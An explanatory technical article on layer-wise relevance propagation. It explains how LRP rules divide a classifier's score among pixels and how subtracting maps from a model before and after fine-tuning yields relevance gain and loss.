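# Layer-wise relevance propagation for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

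## Fine-tuning and the question of what a model relies on

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a neural network's output by dividing one score it computed for an image among the image's pixels. Each pixel's signed share of the score is called its relevance. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a way for a human expert to check a classifier's decision.

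Engineers often take a trained network and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own pictures. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights and possibly also the parts of a picture that its scores depend on. One way to look for such a shift is to compute an LRP map before and after fine-tuning and subtract one from the other. The native model is the network before fine-tuning (papers also call it the base, original, pre-trained or reference model), and the modified model is the network afterwards.

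### From pixels to a score

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one number per class. It works in layers of small units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function ρ:

aⱼ = ρ(Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the output of neuron i in the layer below, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from i to j. A common choice for ρ is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Because ρ is nonlinear, the effect of one pixel on the score depends on the values of the other pixels. Without the nonlinearity, the layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, and the score would be easy to explain because each pixel's share would be its value times its weight.

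The last layer outputs one logit per class, which can take any value. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If the logits for horse, dog and car are 2, 1 and 0, softmax returns about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probability of "horse" can therefore rise only because the logit for "dog" fell, which is a reason to explain the logit rather than the probability.

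### Three ways to fine-tune

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) writes a classifier as f(x) = v·g(x). The feature extractor g turns an image x into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer v takes a weighted sum of them. Full fine-tuning adjusts both g and v, while last-layer training, or linear probing, fits only v.

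Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise that *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) calls the de facto standard among methods that train few parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that W = W₀ + BA. If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the thin matrices have a width (the rank) of 2, training adjusts 4,000 numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero (*Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation*, 2026), so the correction leaves the model's output unchanged until training begins.

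The three methods differ enormously in how much they can change. Hergenröther and Orvieto (2025), in *A note on data-efficient finetuning of vision foundation models*, applied all of them to one network, VMamba-B, on a dataset of texture photographs with 47 classes:

| Method | What training changes | Trainable parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | A new last layer | 48,175 | 67.45% |
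| LoRA, rank 2 | Thin correction matrices and a new last layer | 740,911 | 75.00% |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight, with a new last layer | 87,601,967 | 73.30% |

LoRA beat full fine-tuning here with under 1% of the trainable parameters, and it did so on five of the six networks they tried.

A small change to the weights can produce a large change in the attribution map. In last-layer training the features stay identical, but the new last layer can weight them quite differently. *How to Probe* (2025) reports that the training details of this layer, which holds under 10% of a model's parameters, affect attribution maps much more than the choice of pre-training scheme does. A new last layer also creates a more basic problem, because at first the two models have no common score to explain. The native model has logits for its old classes but none for the new textures.

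### Equal accuracy, different evidence

After fine-tuning, the usual check is accuracy on test images. Accuracy counts correct answers and is silent on which pixels produced them.

The best-known example is in *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), which compared a fine-tuned deep network with a Fisher-vector model on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs in 20 categories. A Fisher-vector model is an older design that summarises the statistics of many small image patches and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. Average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures containing the class above the rest, was nearly equal on "horse", at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher-vector model. But in the LRP maps, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher-vector model's relevance lay on a copyright tag in the bottom-left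 corner.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) report that about a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. When they cut the tag out, the Fisher-vector model's horse score dropped sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher-vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". The evidence that the model relied on the tag comes from these interventions, though the map suggested where to cut.

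The horse case compares two designs, so it is limited evidence about fine-tuning. But the deep network also had a flaw, which Lapuschkin and colleagues trace to the final fine-tuning phase of its training. The network accepted only square images, so the team had padded the borders of other pictures. On aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. The team missed this when they inspected the maps by eye, and found it only by clustering a large number of LRP maps. Changing the style of padding strongly affected the network's output.

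Researchers call this behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. The fault can predate fine-tuning. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses tools that build on LRP to show that such effects are widespread in models that learn without labels, including the large general-purpose models that people fine-tune. If fine-tuning left such a fault unchanged, it would appear equally in both maps, and subtracting one map from the other would remove it.

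Two models with similar accuracy on familiar images can differ more on unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with training only the last layer, averaging accuracy over ten datasets. On images like those in training, full fine-tuning scored 85% and last-layer training 83%. On images from a different source, such as sketches in place of photographs, full fine-tuning scored 59% and last-layer training 66%. They prove a version of the effect for simple two-layer linear networks. Full fine-tuning changes the features only along directions that occur in the training images. The last layer adapts to those changed features, and then fits badly on unfamiliar images, whose features have changed less.

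Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, put a translucent watermark on 80% of their dog pictures and 20% of their cat pictures and trained networks to tell the animals apart. On test images with the same pattern, these networks reached an AUROC of 0.92. (AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random dog picture above a random cat picture, so 0.5 is guessing.) Networks trained with the watermark on half of each class reached only 0.89 on those images, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the networks that exploit the watermark. When the watermark no longer tracked the class, those networks' AUROC fell to 0.79.

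The same experiment raises a problem for attribution maps, including those made with LRP. Clark and colleagues ran five attribution methods, two of them variants of LRP, and all five gave the watermark high importance whether or not the networks had learned to use it. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, while its link with the class during training explained at most 3%. The analysis used absolute values, so it lost any information in the sign of the relevance. Still, a before-and-after comparison is meant to detect the effect of training, and that effect was tiny in their data. High relevance in one map is therefore weak evidence of reliance, and anyone subtracting two maps has to show that the difference is more than noise.

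### What an attribution map measures

An attribution map assigns a number to every pixel of one image, for one output of one model. People usually view it as a heatmap over the image. The meaning of the number depends on the method, and the main distinction is whether it measures sensitivity or contribution.

A pixel's sensitivity is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly, and its contribution is how much of the output it accounts for. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) explain the difference in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* with a linear classifier, f(x) = Σₚ xₚwₚ, where xₚ is the value of pixel p and wₚ its weight. The contribution of pixel p is xₚwₚ. Its sensitivity is |wₚ| or wₚ², depending on the variant, neither of which includes the pixel's value.

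Suppose an image has two pixels, with weights 3 and 0.5 and values 0 and 4, so the score is 2. The first pixel has a much higher sensitivity, but the second accounts for the entire score. If fine-tuning raises the first weight to 5, the sensitivity map changes, but the contribution map and score for this image stay the same because the first pixel is zero. On another image, where that pixel has the value 1, its contribution rises from 3 to 5. Comparing contributions can therefore detect a changed weight only on images where the corresponding pixel is nonzero.

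Sensitivity maps and LRP maps also differ on real photographs. For a picture of a scooter, Samek and colleagues found high sensitivity on the empty street, because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the score. The LRP map, which shows contributions to the score, highlighted the scooter.

Measuring an input's contribution requires a zero point, whereas measuring sensitivity does not. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) show this in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* for a simple method that multiplies each input by its gradient (the rate at which the output changes with that input). The products add up approximately to f(x) − f(0), the output minus what the model would return for an all-zero input. With raw pixels, zero usually means black. If the software first subtracts the average from every value, as is common, zero means average, and pixels close to the average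 get little credit. They then tested several methods on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations from chaos theory, for which they could derive reference answers from the equations. The methods measured distinct quantities rather than approximating a single true explanation.

Many studies of fine-tuned models use methods other than LRP. Input gradients measure how sensitive a class score is to each pixel, using the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. Grad-CAM weights each grid of neuron outputs in an inner layer of a convolutional network by its average gradient, then combines the grids into a coarse map. The map is enlarged to the size of the image, for example by bilinear interpolation in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026). Attention maps show how strongly a transformer, a network that divides the image into patches, mixes information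 from one patch into another. Raw attention maps are not specific to any class. Unlike these methods, LRP divides the class score among the pixels, so the pixel values add up to the score, at least approximately.

The choice of explanation method can change which network appears most stable during fine-tuning. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks on chest X-rays, first with most layers frozen and then with those layers free to change. They used two relatives of Grad-CAM to compare maps from the two phases on 2,430 images that every network had classified correctly both times. They measured how much the highlighted areas overlapped, with 1 meaning identical. Under LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was the most stable at 0.777, and DenseNet201 scored 0.699. Under Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was the most stable at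 0.690, and InceptionV3 scored 0.643. These results show that highlighted areas can move during fine-tuning even when the classifications stay correct, but the study didn't test LRP, which may give different results.

### From one decision to two models

Bach and colleagues designed LRP for the narrower task of explaining the output f(x) of one trained classifier, which is positive when the class is present. They look for pixel relevances Rₚ that sum to f(x), with positive values as evidence for the class and negative values as evidence against it. LRP requires no retraining or pixel-level labels. They define it by constraints, chiefly conservation, meaning that total relevance is the same in every layer. Many propagation rules (formulas for passing relevance down from one layer to the next) satisfy those constraints, and they can produce different maps of the same decision.

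This definition involves only one model. Conservation makes the relevance in each map sum to its own model's score, but it does not establish that maps from two models are on a common scale.

Researchers soon began using relevance maps to compare networks. Samek and colleagues compared maps from two networks and found that GoogleNet's relevance was sparser than CaffeNet's and more concentrated on animals' faces. Lapuschkin and colleagues followed a single design through training, which is closer to fine-tuning. As a network learned the video game Breakout, they divided the average relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel by the average over the whole frame, and plotted these ratios over six training runs. The paddle gained importance as the network learned to control the ball. Later the relevance moved to the corners of the playing field, where the network had learned to dig tunnels.

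For a native and a modified model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose one image and prepare it in the same way for both models.
2. Run both models on it and take the same output from each, for example the logit for "horse".
3. Apply LRP to each model with the same propagation rules, which gives two relevance maps.
4. Subtract the native model's map from the modified model's map, pixel by pixel. Positive values in this difference map are relevance gain, and negative values are relevance loss.

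## How layer-wise relevance propagation computes one map

Computing an LRP map takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. In the forward pass, the network computes its scores as usual, and the software stores every neuron's output. The analyst picks one score to explain. In the backward pass, the software divides that score among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the next layer down, and so on down to the pixels. A colour pixel has three input values, so the software adds up their relevance to get one number per pixel.

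In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues start the backward pass by setting the relevance of the chosen class's output neuron to its logit and the relevance of all other output neurons to zero. The chosen class is usually the one the network predicted, but it can be another class. If the network mistakes a horse for a dog, starting from "horse" shows which pixels supported the correct answer.

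The relevance in a map has to add up to the logit, so the logit's sign affects the map. A logit of −3 gives a map that sums to about −3. If the propagation rules allow only positive shares, no pixel in that map can have positive relevance.

### Dividing relevance within one layer

Suppose neuron j already holds relevance Rⱼ. Each neuron i in the layer below contributed zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j's sum, which was zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ. A propagation rule turns these contributions into shares sᵢⱼ. The relevance of neuron i is then the total it collects from all the neurons it feeds:

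Rᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼRⱼ

The simplest rule, LRP-0, makes each share proportional to the contribution:

sᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ / zⱼ

A neuron gets a large share if it was strongly active and its connection to j had a large weight. A neuron with an output of zero gets nothing. If a contribution has the opposite sign to the sum, its share is negative, so an input that reduced an active neuron's output receives negative relevance from it if that neuron's own relevance is positive.

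These formulas omit the nonlinear function ρ. Bach and colleagues point out that once Rⱼ is fixed, the choice of ρ does not affect how Rⱼ is divided. It does affect how much relevance neuron j receives from above, because that depends on its output aⱼ. Pooling layers shrink a grid of neuron outputs. If a pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood, the neuron with that value receives all the relevance. If the layer averages the values, LRP treats it as a linear layer with equal weights. Batch normalisation, which rescales neuron outputs, is usually merged into the neighbouring layer before LRP starts.

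A network small enough to work by hand shows the whole procedure. It has one object pixel, x₁ = 2, and one background pixel, x₂ = 1. It has two hidden neurons, one output and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 1

f = 2h₁ + h₂ = 7

The output starts with relevance 7. Its sum includes 2 × 3 = 6 from h₁ and 1 from h₂, so they receive relevance 6 and 1. Next, h₁ passes 4 of its 6 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, because they contributed 2 and 1 to its sum. For h₂, x₁ contributed 2 and x₂ contributed −1, which sum to 1, so its relevance of 1 splits into shares of 2 and −1.

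| | Received from h₁ | Received from h₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (object) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| x₂ | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The LRP-0 map is therefore (6, 1). The background pixel's value is small because the pixel raised h₁ and lowered h₂, and these two larger effects partly cancel.

### Conservation and biases

The total of 7 in every layer is no accident. Without biases, zⱼ is just the sum of the contributions, so the LRP-0 shares handed out by any one neuron add up to 1. Adding up the relevance of the lower layer and swapping the order of the two sums gives

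Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ = Σⱼ Rⱼ (Σᵢ zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) = Σⱼ Rⱼ

The relevances in each layer have the same total as those in the layer above. The top layer starts with f(x), so the pixel relevances also sum to f(x). Neurons that ReLU sets to zero don't change this total, because they contribute nothing to the layer above and so receive no relevance to pass down.

Conservation alone is a weak requirement. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The rule preserves the total but gives every input relevance with the same sign as the score, even inputs whose contributions had the opposite sign. They suggest also requiring that, when a neuron has positive relevance and a positive sum, an input with a larger positive contribution never gets a smaller share than an input with a smaller one.

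Biases break the equality. With a bias, the contributions of the inputs no longer add up to zⱼ, and the inputs of neuron j together receive

Rⱼ(1 − bⱼ/zⱼ)

The remainder, Rⱼbⱼ/zⱼ, goes to the bias. Treating the bias as an extra input with a constant value of 1 conserves the total relevance, but that input isn't a pixel, so its share doesn't appear on the map.

Suppose h₁ in the small network has a bias of 1. Then h₁ = 4 and the score rises to 9. The output gives h₁ relevance 8, of which x₁ receives 4, x₂ receives 2 and the bias receives 2. The pixel map is still (6, 1), which sums to 7 while the score is 9. With a bias of −1, h₁ is 2 and the score is 5, but the map is again (6, 1). The bias now receives −2, so the pixel relevances sum to more than the score. Two models whose scores differ by 4 can thus have identical LRP-0 maps, so it is sensible to check any map by computing how much relevance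 the biases received.

### When LRP-0 equals gradient times input

The map stayed the same because LRP-0 in a ReLU network gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, which is called gradient times input. Both hidden neurons are active around the example image, so the network simplifies to f = 2(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂. The gradients are 3 and 1, and multiplying them by the inputs 2 and 1 gives (6, 1). A bias shifts the score but doesn't change these gradients as long as the same neurons stay active.

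The general proof writes the relevance of each neuron as its output times some factor, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. At the output this holds with a factor of 1, because the relevance there is the score itself. One step of LRP-0 then gives

Rᵢ = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (aⱼ/zⱼ) cⱼ

so the new factor is cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (aⱼ/zⱼ) cⱼ. For ReLU, aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, which is exactly the slope of ReLU. With the slope in that place, the formula for cᵢ is the chain rule for the gradient of the score. At the pixels, relevance is therefore xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

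The equality holds only if every layer uses LRP-0, with any bias included in zⱼ, and the activation function's slope equals aⱼ/zⱼ. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU common in transformers, doesn't meet the slope condition. At zⱼ = 1, aⱼ/zⱼ is about 0.84, while the slope is about 1.08.

This link also explains the main weakness of LRP-0, which is that its maps become noisy in deep networks. Gradients in these networks can change erratically between nearly identical images, a problem known as shattered gradients. On a ReLU network there is little reason to use LRP-0 instead of gradient times input, so the practical case for LRP depends on its other rules.

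### Rules that reduce noise

In the table, w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. The last column gives the small network's map, with the object listed first.

| Rule | Share sᵢⱼ | Negative evidence | Example map |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | zᵢⱼ / zⱼ | Kept in full | (6, 1) |
| LRP-ε | zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) | Kept, but weak neurons shrink | (4, 1) with ε = 1 |
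| LRP-γ | aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) | Reduced | (5.33, 1.67) with γ = 1 |
| z-plus | aᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ⁺ | Removed | (5, 2) |
| Bounded input | (xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − uᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − uₖwₖⱼ⁻) | Measured against the pixel range | (4.4, 2.6) for a range of 0 to 4 |

LRP-ε adds a small constant, ε, to the magnitude of the denominator. When a neuron's inputs nearly cancel but it holds substantial relevance, LRP-0 produces huge shares of opposite sign. For example, contributions of 2 and −1.9 turn a relevance of 1 into shares of 20 and −19. Setting ε to 0.1 halves those shares.

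However, ε also absorbs relevance. Without biases, the inputs of a neuron with a positive sum zⱼ receive only Rⱼ · zⱼ/(zⱼ + ε), so a very large ε would absorb nearly all the relevance. The example applies ε = 1 at the two hidden neurons, which is far larger than usual, to make the effect visible. h₁ has a sum of 3 and loses a quarter of its relevance of 6, while h₂ has a sum of 1 and loses half of its relevance of 1. The pixels receive 5 of the original 7. Neurons with small sums lose the largest fraction, so LRP-ε maps are sparser as well as more stable.

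LRP-γ and z-plus reduce noise by favouring positive contributions. In the small network, they change only how h₂'s relevance of 1 is divided between the inputs. Z-plus ignores the negative contribution of x₂, so x₁ receives all of the 1 and the map is (5, 2). LRP-γ equals LRP-0 when γ is zero and approaches z-plus as γ grows. Both rules assume that inputs are zero or positive, as the outputs of ReLU layers are. Z-plus is also a case of the older alpha-beta rule, which weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. Z-plus uses α = 1 and β = 0.

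Both (6, 1) and (5, 2) conserve the score, and both are valid LRP maps of the same network and image. The background accounts for one-seventh of the score in the LRP-0 map and two-sevenths in the z-plus map. Its relevance rises from 1 to 2 without any change to the model, so a statement such as "the background doubled in relevance" is meaningless unless the writer names the rule.

Pixels need a separate rule because image preprocessing often makes their values negative. The bounded input rule (zB) uses the lowest and highest values a pixel can take, lᵢ and uᵢ. It credits a pixel with a positive weight for being above the minimum, and a pixel with a negative weight for being below the maximum. In the example, the background pixel x₂ has a weight of −1 on its connection to h₂. Its value is 1 and its maximum is 4, so the rule credits it with 3 for suppressing h₂ less than it could have, and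 credits x₁ with 2. The background therefore receives 60% of the relevance h₂ passes down, whereas LRP-0 gave it a negative share. The credit depends on the assumed range, so with a maximum of 2 the map would be about (4.67, 2.33).

Samek and colleagues connect most of these rules to Taylor expansions, which approximate a function from its value and slope at a reference point. Each rule corresponds to a different reference point for a single neuron. The point for LRP-0 is zero, which is far from the actual data, and they say this lets irrelevant factors into the explanation. The points for LRP-ε and LRP-γ are closer to the data. The alpha-beta rule has this kind of justification only in its z-plus form.

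### Why practitioners mix rules by depth

The layers of a convolutional network differ in what they do, and Samek and colleagues recommend choosing rules accordingly:

- LRP-0 only for the very top layers, where the function from there to the score is simple.
- LRP-ε for the fully connected layers near the output and the uppermost convolutional layers.
- LRP-γ or an alpha-beta rule for the lower convolutional layers.
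- The bounded input rule for the pixel layer.

They change the rule in the lower layers because many stacked convolutions make the function strongly nonlinear, so it is hard to identify the positive or negative effect of each pixel. Favouring positive contributions spreads relevance over groups of neighbouring pixels, which is easier to do reliably but makes the map less selective. Samek and colleagues find that z-plus tends to mark too much of the image in a typical classifier, and using z-plus in many layers of a network can give maps that barely depend on its later layers.

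The recommendation comes from experience with certain networks and tasks. For a model that answers questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, Samek and colleagues used z-plus throughout the image-processing part, because an earlier quantitative comparison had found it better than a mixture of rules. For a convolutional network that classifies text, LRP-ε worked well. They suggest z-plus in every hidden layer as a default for an unfamiliar ReLU network, since it has no setting to tune. If map quality can be measured objectively, they suggest searching over rules and settings like other hyperparameters.

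### Residual connections

The rules so far assume that each layer feeds only the next one. In a residual network, or ResNet, a skip connection carries a block's input around the block and adds it to the block's output. The backward pass must then divide the relevance of that sum between the skip connection and the block.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, tested two ways to do so. Symmetric splitting gives each path half. Ratio-based splitting divides the relevance by the absolute size of what each path delivered, neuron by neuron:

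R_skip = R · |h_skip| / (|h_skip| + |h_block|)

and likewise for the block. Both conserve relevance. Within the two paths they used z-plus.

They scored maps on ResNet50 with the insertion-deletion score. A map scores higher if adding its top-ranked pixels to a blank image quickly raises the class probability, and removing them from the full image quickly lowers it. On 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their full method scored 54.5%, Grad-CAM 37.1%, and their conventional LRP baseline 1.1%. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the scores were 58.2%, 45.3% and 1.1%. Evidently, an LRP program that handles skip connections badly can produce maps that are close to useless by this measure.

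With ratio-based splitting on all skip connections, the insertion-deletion score on ImageNet was 54.5%. Symmetric splitting lowered it to 51.7%, and sending no relevance through skip connections that merely copy their input lowered it to 51.0%. Rounding the finished map to eight levels had a larger effect, raising one variant's score from 37.6% to 51.0%. That gain probably doesn't reflect better relevance, because the score depends only on the order of the pixels, and rounding can change it only by creating ties that the program breaks differently. Rounded values also need not add up to the model's output score, so anyone who plans to subtract two maps should keep the unrounded ones.

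Ratio-based splitting also has a theoretical weakness, because it can give a block positive relevance for a neuron that the block suppressed. Suppose the skip connection delivers 3, the block delivers −1, and their sum of 2 holds relevance 2. LRP-0 would pass 3 to the skip connection and −1 to the block, whereas ratio-based splitting passes 1.5 and 0.5. Ratio-based splitting uses the same absolute-value formula that Bach and colleagues used to show that conservation doesn't guarantee a sensible map. It does avoid the very large opposing values that LRP-0 can produce when the two paths nearly cancel.

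Otsuki and colleagues checked conservation on 100 images and found that relevance summed to the model's output at the pixels and at two points inside the network. The output they used was the class probability rather than the logit, which matters for comparisons because the probability also depends on the logits of the other classes.

### Attention and layer normalisation

A vision transformer turns each image patch into a list of numbers, called a token. An attention layer computes three more lists from each token, the query, the key and the value. The layer multiplies queries by keys to get a matching score for every pair of tokens, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights A. The output is the weighted sum of the values V, O = A · V. The rules for ordinary layers don't cover the softmax, the multiplication of two quantities that both depend on the image, or the layer normalisation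 that transformers apply between steps.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived a rule for each of these operations.

When two factors are multiplied, AttnLRP gives each half of the product's relevance, because the product would be zero if either factor were zero. For example, if an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 12 to give 6, AttnLRP credits each with 3. Gradient times input would credit each with 6, which doubles the total.

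**Layer normalisation** subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers leaves the result almost unchanged, so the gradient-times-input values add up to nearly zero and almost all the relevance disappears. AttnLRP treats the standard deviation as a constant, following an earlier method, CP-LRP. This makes the operation linear, so the usual rules can handle it.

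**Softmax.** If sᵢ is the softmax output for input xᵢ, and Rᵢ′ is the relevance of that output, then AttnLRP computes

Rᵢ = xᵢ(Rᵢ′ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

This rule does not pass all the relevance on to the inputs. When N inputs are all zero, softmax still returns 1/N for each, as if it had a bias, and Achtibat and colleagues assign part of the relevance to that bias. Earlier methods enforced strict conservation and could assign relevance to an input whose value was zero, so the layer below had to divide by zero. In one example with a language model, relevance values stayed between −4 and 4 under AttnLRP but reached about 10¹⁵ under two of the earlier methods, whose maps looked like random noise.

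The softmax formula gives another reason to start from a logit. When a classifier is almost certain of one class, its softmax output for that class is close to 1. If the backward pass starts from that probability, the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel, and almost no relevance reaches the logits. Achtibat and colleagues therefore remove the final softmax before running AttnLRP.

One test compared relevance maps on ViT-B-16, a vision transformer. The test removed parts of ImageNet pictures in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two resulting score curves. A larger area means a more faithful map. Gradient times input scored 0.80. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. It scored 2.53 with LRP-ε in the linear layers and 6.06 with LRP-γ. AttnLRP, also with LRP-γ,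 scored 6.19.

The rule for the ordinary linear layers mattered far more on this network than the rule for attention. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax in standard vision transformers when speed is important. Their version of LRP-γ handles negative inputs, unlike the ReLU version, but γ has to be tuned to the model and dataset. They saw little visible noise in language models and used LRP-ε there.

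A transformer map with "LRP" in its name may not be an LRP map. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations left out the layers between the attention steps, where much of a transformer's computation happens. Another popular method combines LRP with gradients and attention maps. Achtibat and colleagues note that its result approximates a mean squared relevance, so the result no longer divides the score among the inputs.

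### Relevance that belongs to position

Attention alone does not account for the order of the patches, so transformers add positional encodings, which are numbers that distinguish one location from another. In the simplest design, the network adds a learned position vector P to the patch's vector E before the first layer. When relevance propagates back to the sum P + E, part of it belongs to P.

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) shows that ignoring this part violates conservation. Its method, PA-LRP, applies LRP-ε to the addition of E and P to compute relevance for each separately. For models that encode position by rotating the queries and keys in each attention layer, PA-LRP also collects relevance for the rotations. It then adds the two kinds of relevance at each patch to produce the final map.

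The benefit was uneven. On three sizes of DeiT, another vision transformer, removing the least relevant parts first preserved accuracy better with PA-LRP than with AttnLRP. For the largest model, the area under the curve was 55.0 with PA-LRP and 52.2 with AttnLRP. Removing the most relevant parts first should make accuracy fall quickly if the map is good. On this test, PA-LRP did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons, by at most 1.2 points.

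A learned position vector is the same for every image, so its relevance resembles that of a bias. Adding this relevance to the patch at that location credits the patch with something its pixels didn't supply. The last step of PA-LRP also keeps only positive values, which removes evidence against the class. As a result, the map need not sum to the score, even though the underlying rules conserve relevance. For comparing two models, it would be more informative to keep the relevance from position and from pixels separate and signed.

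### Software

All of these methods take about as much computation as an ordinary backward pass. Otsuki and colleagues measured 41 milliseconds per image for the forward pass and the map together on a laptop-class machine, compared with about 5 milliseconds for classification alone.

LXT is the software package for AttnLRP and supports both language models and vision transformers. It offers a fast implementation and a slower one that follows the mathematics explicitly and is useful for checking results. Its documentation lists the supported models and explains how to add others. Achtibat and colleagues also cite Zennit, a 2021 toolkit for explaining a model's behaviour across whole datasets.

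Many implementations modify the gradient computation that deep-learning software already provides instead of defining a separate backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a version of LRP-ε that works this way. It changes the local derivatives at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation layers, runs one backward pass and multiplies the result by the input. According to the paper, this matches LRP-ε up to a rescaling in each layer. Rescaling a whole map does not change the ranking of its pixels, but it would affect the difference between two maps if the factor differed between the models.

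Most LRP programs need rules written for each architecture, so supporting a new one takes a lot of work. DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), instead uses the graph of elementary operations that the software records during the forward pass. It works backwards from the output and normally processes each operation once that operation has received all its relevance. If an operation can't yet divide its relevance, DynamicLRP records the step as a "promise" and completes it later.

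LXT's documentation describes LRP as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific purposes, so a company may need permission to use it on its own fine-tuned models.

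## Subtracting two maps: relevance gain and relevance loss

The difference map D compares the relevance of each pixel in the two models, for the same image and the same output:

D = R_modified − R_native

Relevance gain is max(D, 0), which equals D where D is positive and zero elsewhere. Relevance loss is max(−D, 0), the size of the drop where D is negative.

The definition works for any attribution method. *Delta-Audit* (Hemmat and Fatemi, 2025) subtracts attributions in the same way to audit model updates, and tests this on small classical models such as random forests. It uses occlusion, which replaces one input with a typical value and records how far the score falls. With LRP, conservation also ties the total of D to the change in the score.

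### Gain, loss and the change in the logit

Suppose both maps conserve relevance, so that each adds up to its own model's logit. Then

Σ gain − Σ loss = Σ D = Σ R_modified − Σ R_native = f_modified − f_native

If fine-tuning raises the "horse" logit by 2, total gain exceeds total loss by exactly 2. The gain could be 2 with no loss, or 50 with a loss of 48. The sum of gain and loss measures how much relevance moved. This sum is at least as large as the change in the logit and can be far larger, so a lot of relevance can move even when the logit stays the same.

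If B is the relevance that biases and the ε in LRP-ε absorb in each model, the identity becomes

Σ D = (f_modified − f_native) − (B_modified − B_native)

If fine-tuning only added the bias of 1 to h₁ in the small network, the logit would rise by 2, but D under LRP-0 would be zero at both pixels.

The alpha-beta rule can break the identity in another way. According to *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026), the rule conserves relevance only if every neuron receives both positive and negative contributions, an assumption the literature leaves implicit. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with only positive contributions passes down twice the relevance it holds, because there is no negative part to subtract. Applied literally to the small network, the rule turns a score of 7 into pixel relevances of 20 and 6.

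Comparing Σ D with the measured change in the logit is therefore a useful check. Hemmat and Fatemi call the average size of the mismatch the Delta Conservation Error. They use it only as a diagnostic, because occlusion doesn't guarantee that attributions sum to the score. For random forests, the error averaged 29.6 against an average total movement of 36.2, so the changes in attribution were far from adding up to the change in the score.

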